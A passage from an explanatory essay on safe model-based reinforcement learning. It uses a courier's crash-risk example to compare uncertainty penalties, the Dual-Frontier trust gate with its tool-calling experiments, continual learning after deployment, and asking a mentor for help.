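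The courier also can't learn how bad a crash would be from trips that never include one, so she would have to get that information elsewhere. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* examines this problem for agents that train in the nominal environment. Under the worst model in the set, the agent may reach states it never visited in training, and the paper shows that learning a nearly optimal robust policy can be intractable without further assumptions. It addresses this by assuming that the lowest possible value is zero, so the agent knows how bad the worst state is without visiting it.

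### Penalties for what the model does not know

Another approach keeps a single model but lowers the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, list the 2020 algorithm MOPO as an example. It plans with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

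Wang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the model from randomness in the environment, and the penalty should depend on the first. If the courier knows that one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash with a loss of 1,000, the penalty does not apply and she can take the fast route, although a tail average would still have ruled it out.

The weak point is $u$, because the planner has to estimate her own ignorance. Suppose she sets the penalty at $3/\sqrt{n}$ for a route with $n$ recorded trips. With 100 trips on the fast route and 10,000 on the slow one, the routes are worth 0.70 and 0.77, so she takes the slow one. With 10,000 crash-free trips on each, the fast route is again worth more, at 0.97 to 0.77. But even an accurate log of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no crash, so the penalty can become too small to change her choice before any crash is recorded.

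Estimating $u$ from the disagreement between several models doesn't solve this, because models trained on the same crash-free log all predict that the route is safe.

### The Dual-Frontier gate

Zhu and colleagues, who split regret into agent deficiency and model effect, also propose a rule for deciding when to trust a model. It compares a plan the model recommends with a reference plan. Let $S$ be the estimated advantage of the new plan in the model, $B$ a bound on how far the model's errors can distort that advantage, and $\xi$ an allowance for having simulated only a limited number of runs. The agent adopts the new plan only if

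$$T=S-B-\xi>0$$

If $S$ exceeds $\xi$ but $T$ is not positive, the plan looks promising but the evidence is too weak, so the agent collects more data about that comparison. If $S$ does not exceed $\xi$, the agent sets the plan aside. Zhu and colleagues call the method Dual-Frontier because it draws one boundary around plans worth checking and another around plans worth adopting.

The proof rests on a short inequality. For a new plan $\pi_1$ and a reference $\pi_0$, with true values $J$ and predicted values $\hat J$,

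$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_0)\ge\hat J(\pi_1)-\hat J(\pi_0)-|J(\pi_1)-\hat J(\pi_1)|-|J(\pi_0)-\hat J(\pi_0)|$$

The model's estimate of the advantage can be too high by at most the sum of its errors about the two plans. If $B$ is at least as large as that sum, a positive $T$ guarantees a real improvement. Another theorem covers agents that replan at every step. The agent applies the test in each state and uses the reference wherever the test fails, so each departure from the reference adds expected value.

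Suppose the slow route is the courier's reference. Her model predicts an advantage of 0.2 for the fast route, but its error for that route is 0.5. Any valid $B$ is therefore at least 0.5, and the gate rejects the fast route. If the loss from a crash is 1,000, the error is only 0.1, and with a $B$ of 0.1 the gate correctly accepts the fast route. The paper's general formula, which adds an error limit for each route, gives a looser $B$ of 0.2002, so the gate would reject the better route by 0.0002.

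The gate prevents only new mistakes, so it does not protect a courier who already takes the fast route. Her reference is then the dangerous plan, and because her model predicts that the slow route would be worse by 0.2, the gate leaves her on the fast one.

#### Where the error bound comes from

Everything depends on $B$, which raises the same difficulty as the size of a robust set. Zhu and colleagues offer two main ways to obtain $B$.

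One approach is to sample every action in every state often enough to limit the model's error everywhere. With three states and two routes to sample, their formula would require about 9 billion trips on each route before the courier could accept the fast one with 95% confidence, even if it were perfectly safe. The earlier calculation, designed for rare events, needed only about 75,000 crash-free trips. Their formula requires so many more because it assumes a tiny probability is as hard to estimate as the bias of a coin.

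The other is calibration, in which the designer measures the model's error on past comparisons with known answers and sets $B$ high enough to cover, say, 95% of them. If new comparisons resemble the old ones, the error exceeds $B$ at most 5% of the time, but calibration doesn't limit how far it exceeds $B$ in those cases.

Suppose a delivery firm chooses between a fast and a slow route in each of thousands of towns, and in 1% of them the fast route has a crash risk that the firm's model misses. If the model is exactly right everywhere else, calibration can give a $B$ of zero. The firm then accepts every fast route and is wrong in 1% of towns, which is within the guaranteed 5% whether a crash costs 5,000 or 50 million. The guarantee also covers all comparisons, not just the accepted ones, so if the gate accepted only 5% of plans, all of them could be harmful without violating it.

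#### The experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested the gate in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions. Across 11,520 comparisons, an agent that followed every plan with a positive predicted advantage made a harmful choice 5.10% of the time. The gate reduced this to 0.30%. The strictest version of the gate sometimes accepted nothing when there was little data.

They then tried it on language models that call software tools. The agent wrote a tool call, and a separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. Each rule chose between the same two answers. They calibrated the gate on 20% of the requests and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average percentage of requests completed correctly on three benchmarks.

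| When the agent follows the world model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Always | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| When its confidence is high | 68.7 | 72.5 |
| When repeated proposals agree | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| When predicted risk is low | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| When the gate accepts | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Following the world model blindly was worse than ignoring it, mostly because of one benchmark, BFCL v4, where Llama's success rate fell from 69.1% to 22.5%. Much of the gate's gain came from its simplest part, accepting any revision with a positive predicted advantage, which alone brought Llama to 84.6%. Removing only $B$, the bound on model error, from the full rule gave 87.3%, so the bound added about four points.

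Some of the results look surprisingly good. The gate can succeed only if at least one of the two answers is right. On the NexusRaven benchmark, Llama's own answers failed 43.7% of the time and the revisions 36.8%. If those failures were independent, both answers would be wrong on about 16% of requests, yet the gate failed on only 1.9%. The original answers and the revisions must have failed on almost entirely different requests, which is possible but needs explaining. The paper is still under review.

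The benchmark also does not test catastrophic losses. It counts a wrong tool call as one failed request, however much damage the call might do in real use. The experiments therefore support the gate for avoiding frequent, ordinary errors. The only evidence that it helps with rare disasters is the theorem, which requires a valid $B$.

### Learning after deployment

If no model can be trusted in advance, an agent might correct its model after deployment. In *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that agents should never stop learning if their environment is too complex to master beforehand and they still receive a reward signal. They count the black swans of Lee and colleagues as a dangerous form of "emergent novelty", one of four reasons why a fixed policy goes out of date.

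Their successful examples involve common mistakes that do little harm, such as a bad code suggestion or a slow ride pickup. The next suggestion or pickup follows within seconds. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and updates its policy about every two hours. It ended up showing 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its matching system learn from each day's rides and earned over \$30 million more a year.

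A courier can learn from an unexpected toll, but not from a first crash that kills her. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible failures undermine long-run average reward, the usual score for continual learners. They also restrict their argument to reward signals that the agent can trust, and a log without crash reports is not a reliable guide to the risk of crashing.

They answer the objection that a fixed, tested policy is safer by pointing out that such a policy degrades as the world changes unless people step in. This is fair if the world changes, but a fixed policy does not degrade on a road that was always dangerous.

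Learning is more useful when agents share what they learn. If 1,000 couriers each make one trip a day, the first crash comes after about ten days on average. A single crash in fewer than 25,000 combined trips makes the slow route look better, so the other 999 couriers could switch to it. But one courier still has to crash first, and sharing doesn't help if that crash is bad enough to ruin the whole firm.

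An agent can avoid even that first crash if somebody else already knows about the danger. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe across all the rounds instead of averaging them, because small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

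Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent must either keep asking its mentor for help forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule, which is that the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks in all others.

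The rule tells an agent to ask when a situation is unfamiliar, whether or not she perceives a risk, so it works even for a courier whose model gives a crash zero probability. She asks before her first trip and the mentor sends her by the slow route, so she never needs to learn the odds of a crash. But a mentor who relies on the same crash-free log will recommend the fast route.
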